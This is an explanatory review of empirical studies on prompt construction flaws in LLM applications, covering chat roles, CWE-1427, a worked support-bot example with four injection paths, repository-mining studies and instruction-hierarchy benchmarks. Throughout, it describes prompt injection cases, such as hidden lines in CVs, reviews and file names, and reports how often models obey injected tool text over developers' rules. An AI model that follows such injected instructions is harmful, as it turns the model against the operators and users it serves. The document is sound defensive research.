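# Prompt construction flaws in real LLM-integrated software: what empirical studies have found

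## How a program assembles a prompt and what counts as a flaw

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. An LLM-integrated application calls such a model from its own code and uses the reply. Shops use these applications to run support chats, recruiters to score CVs, and software teams to review proposed changes. The text that goes into the model is called the prompt. The application's code assembles it at run time from the developer's fixed instructions, the user's words, database records and documents from elsewhere.

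Some parts of a prompt come from people the developer has no reason to trust. If the code puts their text in the wrong place, the model may treat it as instructions, giving them some control over the program. Researchers look for these mistakes in public source code, vulnerability databases and deployed products.

### From a list of messages to one token sequence

An application reaches a model through the provider's API, the interface that other programs can call. A call carries a list of messages, and each message has a chat role, a label that marks whose text it is:

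```python
[{"role": "system", "content": "Answer questions about returns in two sentences."},
 {"role": "user",   "content": "Can I send back shoes I have worn?"}]
```

The system message holds the developer's standing instructions, or system prompt. Two other roles are common: assistant, for the model's earlier replies, and tool, for data returned when the program runs a search or other function that the model has called. OpenAI now uses the name "developer" for the role that holds an application's instructions, and its text-generation guide gives developer messages priority over user messages. The guide compares the developer message to a function definition and the user message to the function's arguments. The comparison fairly describes who should write each message, but text in a user message can sometimes override the developer's instructions, whereas an argument cannot rewrite the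 function that receives it.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless. The model retains nothing between calls, so the application normally resends the whole conversation with each new question. (A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers hold a conversation for a few minutes.) Anthropic also allows developers to write the earlier assistant messages themselves, so a message labeled "assistant" does not necessarily come from the model.

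A model takes in a single sequence of tokens, the short fragments into which software splits text, so software must first convert the list of messages into one sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation of a widely used library for open models, shows this conversion for Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023. The library writes a marker for the system role, then the system text, then an end marker. It does the same for the user's message, then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes from there. Without that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which shares a base model with Zephyr, uses different markers. OpenAI publishes a converter of this kind for its open gpt-oss models.

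Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe a model's input as a single stream that includes instructions, questions, retrieved pages and the model's own reasoning. Role markers in the stream determine how much authority each piece of text has. System text outranks user text, and the model should use tool output as information without following instructions in it. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy, and providers train models to respect it. Privileged channels are the parts of the input that a model learns to obey over user text, chiefly the system prompt and the descriptions of its tools.

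### Templates, injection and taint analysis

Developers seldom write out a message in full. They write a prompt template, which is fixed text with placeholders that the program fills with data when it runs. *CWE-1427* gives a very small example. It is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of numbered types of software and hardware weakness that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. In the example, a tool asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two catalogue entries, and its template has a placeholder for each entry's number. If a user types a number followed by another instruction, both go into the prompt and the chatbot follows the added instruction too, in this case by ending its explanation with pirate verse. The code encodes the chatbot's reply before showing it on a web page, which protects the browser but not the prompt. MITRE's fix is to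 have the program reject any input other than the letters CWE, a hyphen and some digits.

Taint analysis finds such paths by following untrusted data through a program. Data is untrusted if someone other than the developer or the operator (the company that runs the application) can write or change it. It enters at a source, which in MITRE's tool is the pair of numbers the user types, and can do harm at a sink, the call that sends the prompt to the chatbot. A sanitizer is a check or transformation between the two, such as the format check, that makes the data harmless. A route from source to sink with no sanitizer is a possible vulnerability.

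Prompt injection happens when a model follows untrusted data as instructions. It is direct if the user types the data, as in MITRE's tool, and indirect if the data arrives in other content. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's program that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate who never uses the program hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it.

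### A support bot with four flaws

The following function answers customers of an online shoe shop. In it, `llm.chat` stands for any provider's API call and `db` for the shop's database.

```python
def answer(req, customer):
    system = ("You are the support assistant of an online shoe shop. "
              f"The customer's name is {customer.display_name}. "    # 1
              "To look up an order, reply with one SQL query only.")
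    messages = [{"role": "system", "content": system}]
    messages += req["history"]                                       # 2
    reviews = "\n".join(db.reviews(req["product_id"]))
    messages.append({"role": "user", "content":
        f"Reviews of this product:\n{reviews}\n\n"                   # 3
        f"Question: {req['question']}"})
    reply = llm.chat(messages)
    if reply.startswith("SELECT"):
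        return show_table(db.run(reply))                             # 4
    return reply
```

Nothing in it looks outlandish. The bot should greet people by name, the conversation has to live somewhere between calls and the browser already has it, and reviews help with questions about sizing. The numbered comments mark four flaws:

1. User input in the system prompt. Customers choose their own display names, and the code copies the name in among the developer's instructions.
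2. A history that the client can forge. The browser sends the earlier conversation, and the server accepts it, roles included.
3. Third-party text in the user's message. Strangers wrote the reviews, which reach the model under the customer's role.
4. Unchecked model output. The program runs whatever query the model has written.

The customer's question is also untrusted, but the program puts it in the right place, under the customer's own role.

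The query differs from the other flaws because the problem arises after the model has answered. MITRE classifies it separately as CWE-1426, which covers products that do not sufficiently validate a generative model's output. Strictly speaking, it is not a flaw in prompt construction, but it matters to the example because it determines how much someone who has steered the model can extract from the shop.

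### What counts as a prompt construction flaw

The closest thing to an official definition of a prompt construction flaw is CWE-1427, which MITRE added to its catalogue in November 2024. A product has the weakness if it "uses externally-provided data to build prompts" for a language model and "the way these prompts are constructed" causes the model "to fail to distinguish between user-supplied inputs and developer provided system directives". MITRE has since revised the entry three times without changing that wording, according to the change log in CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024).

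The definition is hard to apply to code because it depends on how the model behaves. The shop's bot could have the weakness with this year's model but not with next year's, and nobody could tell by reading the function. A worse problem is that the definition may not separate careful code from careless code. David C holds that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. If so, every program that puts outside text into a prompt has the weakness.

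Defining the flaw by authority avoids both difficulties. A prompt construction flaw is a mistake in the application's code or configuration that gives untrusted data more authority over the model than whoever wrote the data should have. A reviewer can apply this definition by checking who can write each piece of the prompt and under which role it reaches the model. The shop wants customers to ask questions, so a question belongs in a user message. But the customer's display name sits among the assistant's standing instructions, which the shop never meant customers to write. The flaw exists even if a particular model ignores a malicious name, though the damage depends on whether the model obeys it.

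Hard cases mostly depend on who can edit the text, which is not always clear from the code alone. The same line of code is harmless if the shop's staff assign the names. A returns policy loaded from an internal wiki is trusted text while only three managers can edit the page, but it becomes untrusted once every supplier has an account.

The authority test covers some cases that MITRE's entry may not. MITRE cautions that indirect injection, where the prompt draws on third-party sources that should not have been trusted, may belong to a different weakness. Under the authority test, putting reviews under the customer's role is clearly a flaw, because it gives them authority they should not have. The test also excludes some cases that MITRE includes. In MITRE's second example, a joke-telling bot has a secret token in its system prompt and no instruction to guard it, so it reveals the token when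 a user asks. MITRE suggests adding a prohibition to the prompt or, as a stronger measure, keeping secrets out of it. The design is bad, but it is not a prompt construction flaw, because the user's text arrived as user text and gained no extra authority.

Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, though people often use the terms interchangeably, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained. Willison, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, defines injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside the model. A customer who coaxes the shoe shop's bot into explaining how to make a weapon has beaten the provider's training, and the shop's code may have assembled the prompt correctly. Ye and colleagues, however, also count as injection a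 user message that imitates a system prompt to get around the model's policies.

*A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways prompts fail into six groups: specification and intent, input and content, structure and formatting, context and memory, performance and efficiency, and maintainability. Most of these defects involve no attacker. For example, a prompt may ask the model to "make it better" without giving criteria, never state the output format, or bury the question under irrelevant log files. These quality defects make answers worse but don't give anyone control over the model.

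Two of the taxonomy's entries concern security. "Malicious prompt injection" is classed as a defect of input, while "lack of role separation", where a developer runs everything together in one block or ignores the API's role fields, is classed as a defect of structure. The taxonomy thus lists two parts of the same event separately, since the attacker's injection exploits the developer's failure to separate roles. Tian and colleagues built the taxonomy from published research and vendors' guidelines, so it does not show how common either defect is. Part of their remedy for injection is to put policies in system messages, which assumes that models won't let user text override those messages. Even if that were true, it would not help the shop, because its display names are already inside the system message.

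A model can also fail when the program builds the prompt correctly. Suppose the shop moved the reviews into a tool message and the model still obeyed an instruction in one of them. Ye and colleagues describe tool content as material that a model should incorporate but never obey, so the fault would lie in the model rather than the code. The developer could still limit what the model can do, but only the provider could fix it.

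### Where the likeness to SQL injection fails

The term injection comes from databases. In SQL injection, a program pastes a visitor's text into a command in SQL, the language of database queries. A quotation mark in the text ends the value early, and the database treats what follows as part of the command. Prompt injection has the same cause, because the program joins trusted and untrusted strings and the database or model that receives them cannot distinguish them. Taint analysis therefore applies to prompts too, since both cases have a source, a sink and a path between them.

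SQL's two dependable defences have no counterpart in a language model. An escaping function alters the few characters that could end a value early, which works because SQL's grammar fixes which characters those are. A parameterised query keeps the command apart from the values, so the database engine can never interpret a value as an instruction, as David C notes. No escaping function can make text safe for a language model, because no particular character turns a sentence into an order and the model only ever predicts the next token. A program can strip out anything that looks like a role marker, as MITRE recommends, which stops a review from closing its own message and opening another, but an attacker can still give the model instructions in plain language.

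Role fields can look like the missing parameterised query, also called a prepared statement. The security firm Include Security made this comparison in January 2024, writing about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though it granted that the provider has to join all the text together again before the model receives it. It also warned that a developer who copies user data into the system prompt, as with the shop's display name, is no better off than with the older single-string calls. The warning holds up better than the comparison, because a prepared statement guarantees that data stays separate from the command, whereas a model has only learned to take roles into account.

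MITRE nevertheless rates sanitizing user input as highly effective against CWE-1427, and clearly separating input from instructions as only moderately effective. The high rating suits MITRE's example, where every valid input is a short code and the program can reject anything else. The rating is hard to justify for a product review, which can contain any sentence. David C advises caution with filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase them endlessly.

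An April 2023 post in Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025) lists system prompts, escaped delimiters and AI attack detectors among the fixes that people had already tried and found lacking. In November 2025, Willison reported that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues had tested twelve published defences against injection and jailbreaking. Attackers who could adapt their attempts succeeded against most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time. One of the twelve, Spotlighting, marks data to help the model distinguish it from instructions, which is about as close to escaping as anyone has come. Fixed attacks got past it 28 percent of the time, and automated adaptive attacks did so 99 percent of the time.

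So a developer cannot clean the text and has to limit its effects. David C recommends safeguards that do not depend on the model, and repeats a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the shop's bot could not query the order table while its prompt contains reviews, since a reviewer should not be able to read other people's orders.

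### What code, vulnerability records and live probes can show

Source code shows the route that data takes. A researcher can collect a thousand templates, count how many place a request field in the system message, and calculate how common this is in the sample. Code does not show whether the model follows the instructions it receives, whether anyone runs the program, or, often, who can edit a stored field. The count also misses prompts that developers keep outside the repository. OpenAI now tells developers to store production prompts in application code and has scheduled its own hosted prompt objects for shutdown on 30 November 2026, which should make more templates available to study, at least where the code is public. MITRE lists only live testing and design review as ways to detect CWE-1427, and omits static analysis, the automated reading of code without running it.

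A vulnerability record shows that someone found a problem in a named product and that an authorised body gave it a number, but the record may contain little detail. One record in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* describes in two sentences how Windsurf, an AI code editor, appended a file name to the user prompt and followed the instructions in it. This closely resembles the display-name flaw, but the record includes no code or template. GitLab's record links to reports that require permission to read. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 29 vulnerabilities that reference CWE-1427, but such a list does not show how many products were checked and found sound, so it cannot be used to estimate how common the flaw is.

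Probing a live application shows behavior that its code does not. The tester sends input to the deployed product and watches what it does, usually without access to the prompt. A successful attack may therefore point to a construction flaw or to a weak model, and a failed one may only mean that the tester chose the wrong words. MITRE advises running the same test several times, since replies vary, and testing again whenever the model changes. A result applies only to the product and model tested, as they were on that date.

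## How developers write prompts in public code

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, holds tens of thousands of public projects that call a language model. Researchers can collect prompts from these projects, a method called repository mining, to see which chat roles developers use and how often a program fills in part of a prompt at run time. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 distinct prompts this way for *Prompts in the Wild*. They took 36,916 from calls to `chat.completions.create`, OpenAI's function for sending a list of messages, and 20,724 from `PromptTemplate`, a class in the LangChain library that holds a prompt template as one string.

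### Recovering a prompt from source code

Developers often keep the pieces of a prompt in variables and pass them through helper functions, sometimes in other files. The code below simplifies an example that Basmov and colleagues give:

```python
# connector.py
def complete(prompt):
    return client.chat.completions.create(
        model="gpt-3.5-turbo",
        messages=[{"role": "user", "content": prompt}])

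# app.py
mood = "funny"
tweets = "\n\n".join(fetch_tweets(account))
complete(f"Write a {mood} tweet in the style of these:\n{tweets}")
```

The call to the model contains only the name `prompt`, so the extraction software traces `prompt` to the parameter of `complete`, finds where the program calls `complete`, and substitutes the text there. The code sets `mood` to the fixed value "funny", so the software inserts that word. The tweets don't exist until the program runs, so `{tweets}` stays in the recovered prompt as a placeholder.

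The example also puts third-party text in the user's message, as the shoe shop did with its reviews, though Basmov and colleagues chose it only to explain their method.

The search found matching code in 51,393 repositories (a repository is one project's files and their history). The researchers checked 1,000 extracted prompts by hand, then ran the software on the full set and got 145,553 results. They removed results with no readable text, including those containing only placeholders, and exact repeats from the same file, which left 85,209. Removing copies that appeared in different files left 57,640.

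Removing duplicates affects estimates of how common a flaw is. The most copied prompt, which asks the model to answer a question from supplied context and has a placeholder for each, appeared 580 times but counts once in the final collection. A flaw in a popular template would therefore barely change the percentages, even if hundreds of programs contained it.

### Which roles developers use

Most chat prompts have a system message followed by a user message:

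| Messages in the call | Share of chat prompts | Commonest roles, in order |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27% | user (70% of these); system (28%) |
| Two | 64% | system, user (96%) |
| Three | 4% | system, user, user (26%); system, user, assistant (22%); system, system, user (18%) |
| More than three | about 5% | user and assistant in alternation, sometimes after a system message (52%) |

These figures cover only the 36,916 prompts from chat-completion calls, according to a caption in the paper's appendix. The 27 percent share of single-message prompts confirms that the figures exclude LangChain templates. A LangChain template has no role, so Basmov and colleagues store each one as a single message with an undefined role. These templates make up 36 percent of the collection, so the share of single-message prompts would be at least 36 percent if the figures included them.

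Multiplying the shares gives about 61 percent of chat prompts with a system message followed by a user message, 19 percent with a user message alone, and just under 8 percent with a system message alone. At least 72 percent have a system message. So most of these developers use the API's role fields rather than putting everything in one block.

Basmov and colleagues infer that developers treat the system role as fixed configuration and the user role as the place for changing input. The inference is reasonable, but the order of messages can't confirm it. Without its conversation history, the shoe shop's bot would count as an ordinary system-then-user prompt, even though its system message contains a name the customer chose.

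### The missing number

Basmov and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to label each prompt and found that 89 percent include supporting context, such as a document, a conversation or a table for the model to work from. In 94 percent of these prompts the program supplies the context at run time, and in the other 6 percent the developer has written it into the code. So about 84 percent of all the prompts receive context at run time. This time the figures cover LangChain templates as well as chat prompts. The labels seem accurate enough for this purpose, since a hand check of 100 prompts found that the label for fixed or varying context was right in 95.

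The question or task varies less. Nearly every prompt has one, and the program supplies it at run time in 70 percent of cases.

The paper does not report how many placeholders each message role holds, which is the number that matters most for judging how common construction flaws are. The released data could supply a first count, since it stores the role and text of every message and labels the placeholders. But the count would not show who can write each value, because a placeholder can hold anything the software could not work out in advance, including today's date or a setting the operator chose. Finding that out would require tracing each value back to its source with taint analysis.

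The 2,800 or so prompts that have only a system message allow a very rough estimate of how many chat prompts put run-time context in the system message. Any such context in these prompts must be there. If they include context as often as the collection as a whole, about 2,300 of them, or 6 percent of all chat prompts, put it in the system message. The true figure could be lower, because some of these programs probably add a user message that the extraction software could not trace. It could also be much higher, because the estimate leaves out prompts with a system message followed by a user message, which are eight times as numerous.

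### PromptSet and its fragments

Most earlier studies of developers' prompts draw on one collection, *PromptSet*, which Pister, Paul and colleagues (2024) assembled in January 2024. They searched GitHub for Python files that use the OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere or LangChain libraries and downloaded 93,142 of roughly 153,000 matches. These yielded 61,448 distinct prompts from 20,598 repositories.

PromptSet is slightly larger than the 2026 collection but much rougher. Its extraction software reads the arguments of API calls and also collects any variable with "prompt" or "template" in its name, a rule that matched 94,897 times before duplicates were removed. A manual review of 200 files in which the software had found no prompt showed that 36 did contain one.

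The models used in PromptSet also indicate its age. The three most common in its API calls were GPT-3.5 Turbo, davinci-003 and GPT-4, all released in 2022 or 2023. Developers sent davinci-003 a single string with no chat roles, so part of PromptSet cannot show which role developers chose for data.

Pister and colleagues illustrate their search with a program that extracts keywords from Korean text. Its developer wrote instructions with a slot for the text at the end, named the whole template `SYSTEM_PROMPT`, and sent it to GPT-3.5 Turbo as one system message. This is a prompt construction flaw if the text is untrusted. The developer probably saw nothing odd in it, since the slot is part of the template and the template is the system prompt.

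Such cases are also hard to count in PromptSet because many of its entries are fragments, as Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) found in *Prompting in the Wild*. Developers often keep instructions and examples in separate variables and join them just before the call, and PromptSet stores the pieces separately. A fragment may not show its role, and the placeholder may be in another fragment.

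Placeholders may look less common in PromptSet because it contains fragments of prompts. In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) cleaned a subset of PromptSet down to 4,210 prompts and found 2,163 distinct templates among them, or about half. In the 2026 collection, about 84 percent of prompts receive context at run time. The two measures aren't identical, but one would expect a difference of this size if many PromptSet entries were incomplete prompts.

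Mao and colleagues also sorted placeholders into four types, mostly by having GPT-4o (a 2024 model) classify them by variable name, with 81 percent accuracy on a sample of 80. They recorded where each placeholder falls in the template's text, but this does not show its chat role, because the last line of a system message is still system text. They wanted to learn which template designs get models to follow instructions, and did not examine security.

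A placeholder's name suggests what the data is, but only sometimes who wrote it. Tafreshipour and colleagues reproduce a template from the project pyspark-ai that asks a model to pick a link from a list of Google results. The template has three placeholders: `columns` comes from the program's own configuration, `query` from the user, and `search_results` from strangers on the web. These names indicate the source, but a placeholder called `context` or `input` could hold text from any of the three.

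### How prompts change

A template that was safe when its developer wrote it can acquire a new placeholder later. Tafreshipour and colleagues traced the history of the PromptSet files in 1,568 of the more popular and active repositories up to August 2024. They found 1,262 distinct prompt changes in 243 of them. Developers mostly added text or modified what was there, and mostly while building new features. (The part about features deserves little weight, because the researchers had a model classify each change by a method with a reported accuracy of 51 percent.)

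Developers mentioned the prompt change in the commit message, the note saved with a change, only 21.9 percent of the time, and some of those messages read only "Tweak prompts". An auditor who wants to know when customer data first entered a system prompt therefore has to compare versions directly rather than rely on the project's log. One might have expected better records from these projects, which had at least 50 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) and ten contributors.

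### A missing system message as a code smell

A "code smell" is a pattern that lowers the quality of software without necessarily being a bug. Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, compiled nine such patterns for programs that call language models and built a static analysis tool to detect them. They found at least one smell in 73.5 percent of the 692 open-source projects they analyzed.

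Only one of the nine, "No System Message", concerns chat roles, and none covers untrusted data in the wrong role. Most of the others concern settings, such as a missing limit on length or a model version that the developer has not fixed, while "No Structured Output" concerns the form of the reply. A project that never sets the model's temperature (how random its replies are) counts as affected, so the 73.5 percent figure is almost useless as a measure of prompt construction. For missing system messages, a more useful figure comes from Basmov and colleagues, who found that 19 percent of chat prompts consist of a user message alone.

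In a manual audit of 381 files, 91.3 percent of the tool's reports were correct, and it found 71.8 percent of the smells in those files.

Chenail-Larcher and colleagues support treating a missing system message as a smell by citing four research papers and 13 other sources, a category that includes documentation and blog posts. Separating instructions from input is good practice, but a check that only looks for a system message, which the Korean keyword program would pass, can accept the wrong fix. A developer who relabels an entire template as a system message, placeholders included, removes the smell but gives whoever fills the placeholders more authority than before.

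### Testing developers' prompts with known attacks

Counting roles and placeholders leaves open whether a model would obey text inserted into these prompts. Rzig, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Developer Prompts in Practice*, tried it. They removed very short and non-English prompts from PromptSet, which left 40,573, then grouped the rest by number of placeholders and drew a random sample from each group:

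| Placeholders in the prompt | Prompts after cleaning | Prompts sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,620 | 378 |
| 1 | 9,427 | 370 |
| 2 | 6,154 | 362 |
| 3 | 2,204 | 328 |
| 4 | 1,503 | 282 |
| 5 | 464 | 211 |
| 6 or more | 651 | 242 |

The samples add up to 2,173, the number given in the January 2025 preprint, *An Empirically-grounded tool for Automatic Prompt Linting and Repair*. The published version says 2,320 but lists the same groups. (The middle column doesn't quite add up either. It comes to 41,023.)

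To test prompts for vulnerability to injection, Rzig and colleagues gathered 42 known attacks from the open web and an unnamed company's dataset. Each attack is designed to make the model produce an unusual string, so a program can check whether it succeeded. The researchers put an attack into one placeholder, had a model fill the others with plausible harmless values, and sent the finished prompt to GPT-4o. They tried every attack in every placeholder and counted the prompt as vulnerable if any attempt produced the target string.

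By this measure, 10.75 percent of the prompts were vulnerable, or roughly 230 of the 2,173. The 2,173 include 378 prompts with no placeholders, which can't count as vulnerable because they have nowhere to insert an attack. Without them, the rate is about 13 percent.

Neither figure is a good estimate for PromptSet as a whole. Half of the prompts in the cleaned collection have no placeholders, compared with 17 percent of the sample, while prompts with five or more make up 3 percent of the collection and 21 percent of the sample. Rzig and colleagues call the sample representative, but they don't mention weighting the groups by their real size in either version of the paper. If the 13 percent applied to every prompt with a placeholder, the rate for the whole cleaned collection would be about 6.5 percent. It would be lower still if extra placeholders make a prompt easier to attack, which seems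 likely because each one is tested with all 42 attacks.

The result also doesn't measure the share of prompts with a construction flaw, because the test treats every placeholder as if an attacker could fill it. One prompt in the paper, from a journal program, has placeholders for the date, the time and the user's request, but an outsider would normally control only the request. The method also doesn't include a step for restoring the original chat roles, and in the worked example the whole completed prompt appears as a user message. The test therefore can't show whether a developer put customer data in the system prompt.

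The rate measures how often a fixed set of 42 attacks succeeded against GPT-4o using prompts written by real developers. It probably understates how often attacks could succeed, since attackers who adapt to their target do far better than a fixed list, as the tests of published defences showed. Newer models may resist these 42 attacks better, so the rate should not be applied to them.

### Repairing the prompts by rewriting them

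Rzig and colleagues then tried to fix the vulnerable prompts without changing any other code. Their tool, PromptDoctor, uses a model to generate five rewrites of a prompt that keep the same placeholders but are meant to resist a given attack. It tests each rewrite against all 42 attacks and, if no rewrite resists them all, tries again for up to ten rounds. This produced a resistant version for 41.81 percent of the vulnerable prompts, or fewer than 100 prompts.

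In the paper's example, the original prompt asks for question-and-answer pairs in a fixed format. The rewrite adds a sentence telling the model to use only the provided context and leave out extraneous instructions. The attacker's text still arrives in the same place with the same authority, so any construction flaw in the original remains.

The 41.81 percent figure is also generous, because the tool used the same 42 attacks to select rewrites and to count them as fixed. A fair test would have held back some attacks until the end. Even by this measure, well over half of the vulnerable prompts stayed vulnerable after up to ten rounds of rewriting. Rzig and colleagues present the rewrites as provisional and recommend that developers also add safeguards in code.

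### Whose code the samples leave out

PromptSet and the 2026 collection contain only Python. Developers often write web applications in JavaScript or TypeScript, so the samples probably miss much of the code that passes messages between a browser and a server, which is where the shoe shop's forgeable history arose. The 2026 collection also covers only two ways of building a prompt. It misses code that uses Anthropic's own Python library, which has a different call, and Basmov and colleagues note that it also misses projects with their own code for reaching a model.

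Many of the projects are small or inactive. When Mao and colleagues kept only repositories with five stars and an update in the past year, they reduced 14,834 PromptSet records to 2,888. Tafreshipour and colleagues used stricter criteria and kept 1,568 of 18,692 repositories. The 2026 collection applies no such filter, so an abandoned student exercise counts as much as a widely used product. Closed commercial code is absent, so it is unknown whether companies build prompts more carefully. They have more to lose and more people reviewing the code, but they also have more outside data to feed into it.

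The largest gap concerns agents, programs in which a model repeatedly calls tools and reads the results. Basmov and colleagues deliberately excluded prompts designed for agents, reasoning that these differ in structure and need their own dataset. They record system, user and assistant roles but have no category for tool messages. Their figures therefore describe programs that mostly make one call and use the reply, and don't cover where agents put the web pages, emails and files they read.

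## What a chat role guarantees

Most developers in the public samples use the API's role fields. The case for relying on them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer's instructions go in the system role.
2. Untrusted text arrives only in lower roles, such as user and tool.
3. The model ranks instructions by the role they arrive in.
4. Therefore untrusted text cannot override the developer.

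Premises 1 and 2 depend on the developer's code. Premise 3 depends on the model, which must identify the role of each piece of text and then give priority to the higher role. Models tested in 2026 often fail at one or the other, so the conclusion is false as it stands, although correct roles help on some models.

### Whose text ends up in the system role

The application sets each message's role, and the API does not check who wrote the text. This makes keeping other people's text out of the system role harder than putting the developer's instructions in it. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, developers can send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages.

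Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* warns developers not to put tool output, retrieved documents or web content directly in a system message, because doing so gives that text "operator-level authority". But the same page suggests that, on most models, if a user types a new request while the model is still busy with tools, the application should relay the user's words in a system message that introduces them as the user's. This poses little risk in a coding assistant that works for its owner. In the shoe shop's bot, however, it would give a customer's words the shop's authority, with only the introductory phrase to mark them as the customer's.

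Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Position, Role or Label?* that the chat formats of three families of open models put tool definitions in the system or developer turn. A developer who installs a third-party tool may therefore also let a stranger write in that turn, through the tool's description.

### How a model learns to rank roles

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. OpenAI later added the developer role between the system and user roles, as Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe in *IH-Challenge*.

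Guo and colleagues define the ranking exactly. Start with every possible reply, then go through the roles from the highest down. C_i is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions in role i, and B_i is the set still allowed after that role has had its say:

```
B_0 = all possible replies
B_i = B_(i-1) ∩ C_i    if at least one reply is in both sets
B_i = B_(i-1)          otherwise
```

Suppose the shoe shop uses its system message to request two-sentence answers. If a customer asks for a reply in French, the model can follow both instructions, so it writes two sentences in French. If the customer asks for ten paragraphs, the instructions conflict, and the model still writes two sentences.

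The formula only settles conflicts between instructions. If a product review in a tool message contains a request for the bot to mention a rival shop, and neither the shop nor the customer has ruled that out, the formula allows the bot to follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec is stricter and gives tool messages no authority unless a higher-level instruction delegates some to them.

To train the ranking into a model, Guo and colleagues had a language model write small exercises, each with a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a lower-priority message and a short Python program that grades the reply. They varied the exercises because a model trained on only one kind can learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password comes up. During training, another model writes a message for the slot, checks whether the model being trained fails, and revises the message until it runs out of attempts.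 The model being trained then answers the final version several times, and the training reinforces the replies that pass.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way. Its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Its score against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent, so about 12 percent of those attacks still worked. Training made the model more likely to obey the higher role, but no code enforces the ranking when the model runs.

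### What providers' documents promise

The October 2025 Model Spec ranks root rules, which no message can override, above system, developer and user instructions, in that order. Next come guidelines, which are defaults that context can change. Tool messages, the assistant's own earlier messages and quoted text rank last and have no authority of their own. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update to the Spec on 18 August 2026 and do not list this ranking among the changes. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Spec.

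Anthropic uses some of the same words differently:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Role for the application's instructions | Developer (only OpenAI writes system messages) | System |
| Place for results of the application's tools | A tool message | A labeled block inside a user message |
| Two conflicting messages with the application's instructions | The later one wins | The later one wins, even over the opening system prompt |

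According to an older version of Anthropic's API reference, the message list had no system role, and the system prompt went in a separate field. Several recent Claude models accept further system messages during a conversation, but only in certain positions. The chat template for Qwen 3.5, a family of open models, rejects any system message that isn't first. Code that adds a system message partway through a conversation can therefore work with one provider and fail with another.

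Many providers publish no ranking. Gros and Gleave (2026) note in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* that Meta expects its latest model to follow the hierarchy, while many others simply accept requests in OpenAI's format. Developers may assume a ranking that the provider has not promised.

### How often the ranking holds

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the security firm HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations for *IH-Benchmark* on 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions, running each scenario five times. In some, the user asks the model to break a rule in the system message. In others, a tool result contains an instruction the user never gave.

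On average, models kept the system's rule in 84.6 percent of conflicts with users but resisted conflicting tool results only 69.6 percent of the time, with each category of rule weighted equally. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3 percent against users and 97.2 percent against tool results. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 percent against tool results, while Qwen 3 235B scored 5.4 percent. Models that resist users do not reliably resist tool results. Grok 4.20, for example, scored 92.7 percent against users but 61.2 percent against tool results.

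Models were worst at resisting instructions to make small changes to the form of the answer, such as switching language or appending text. They ignored these instructions only 49.8 percent of the time, compared with 94.0 percent for instructions to close other people's support tickets. An appended sentence often doesn't contradict anything the user asked for, in which case the formula allows it.

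Warnings in the system message helped some models much more than others. A detailed warning about injected text raised average resistance to tool results from 63.4 to 76.2 percent. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0 to 88.9 percent, while Qwen 3 235B hardly changed.

The scenarios come from fixed templates that nobody adapted to a particular model, so even a perfect score is weak evidence that the model would resist an attacker who keeps trying.

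### Position, role and label

Unlike other text, a system prompt comes first, has its own role marker, and usually reads like a policy. Any of these could explain why a model obeys it. Laddha and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in October 2026 with 1,080 scenarios, each containing instructions that no single reply can satisfy. For example, the system message may ask for field names in one style while the user and a tool result ask for two others. Code checks which instruction the reply followed.

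They ran 14 open models, most of them with reasoning both on and off, for 26 configurations and almost 1.9 million replies. The table counts only replies that followed one of the competing instructions:

| Model family | A line placed first in the system message beats a later line | The later of two lines outside the system message wins |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6–17% | 69–89% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12–42% | 60–81% |
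| gpt-oss | 63–76% | 51–58% |

The Qwen models mostly followed whichever line came later, even when the earlier one was in the system message. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained on the hierarchy, followed the system line more often, but the lead shrinks if one counts replies in which the model took no action. On that count, the smaller gpt-oss model followed the system line 35 percent of the time and the larger one 51 percent.

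Laddha and colleagues also sent the same line, with the same text label, once in the system role and once in a user message. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, models followed the system version less often in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the role, however. The chat formats put tool definitions in the system turn, so changing the role also moved the line relative to those definitions. In formatting tasks, which had no tools, the drop did not appear in any configuration.

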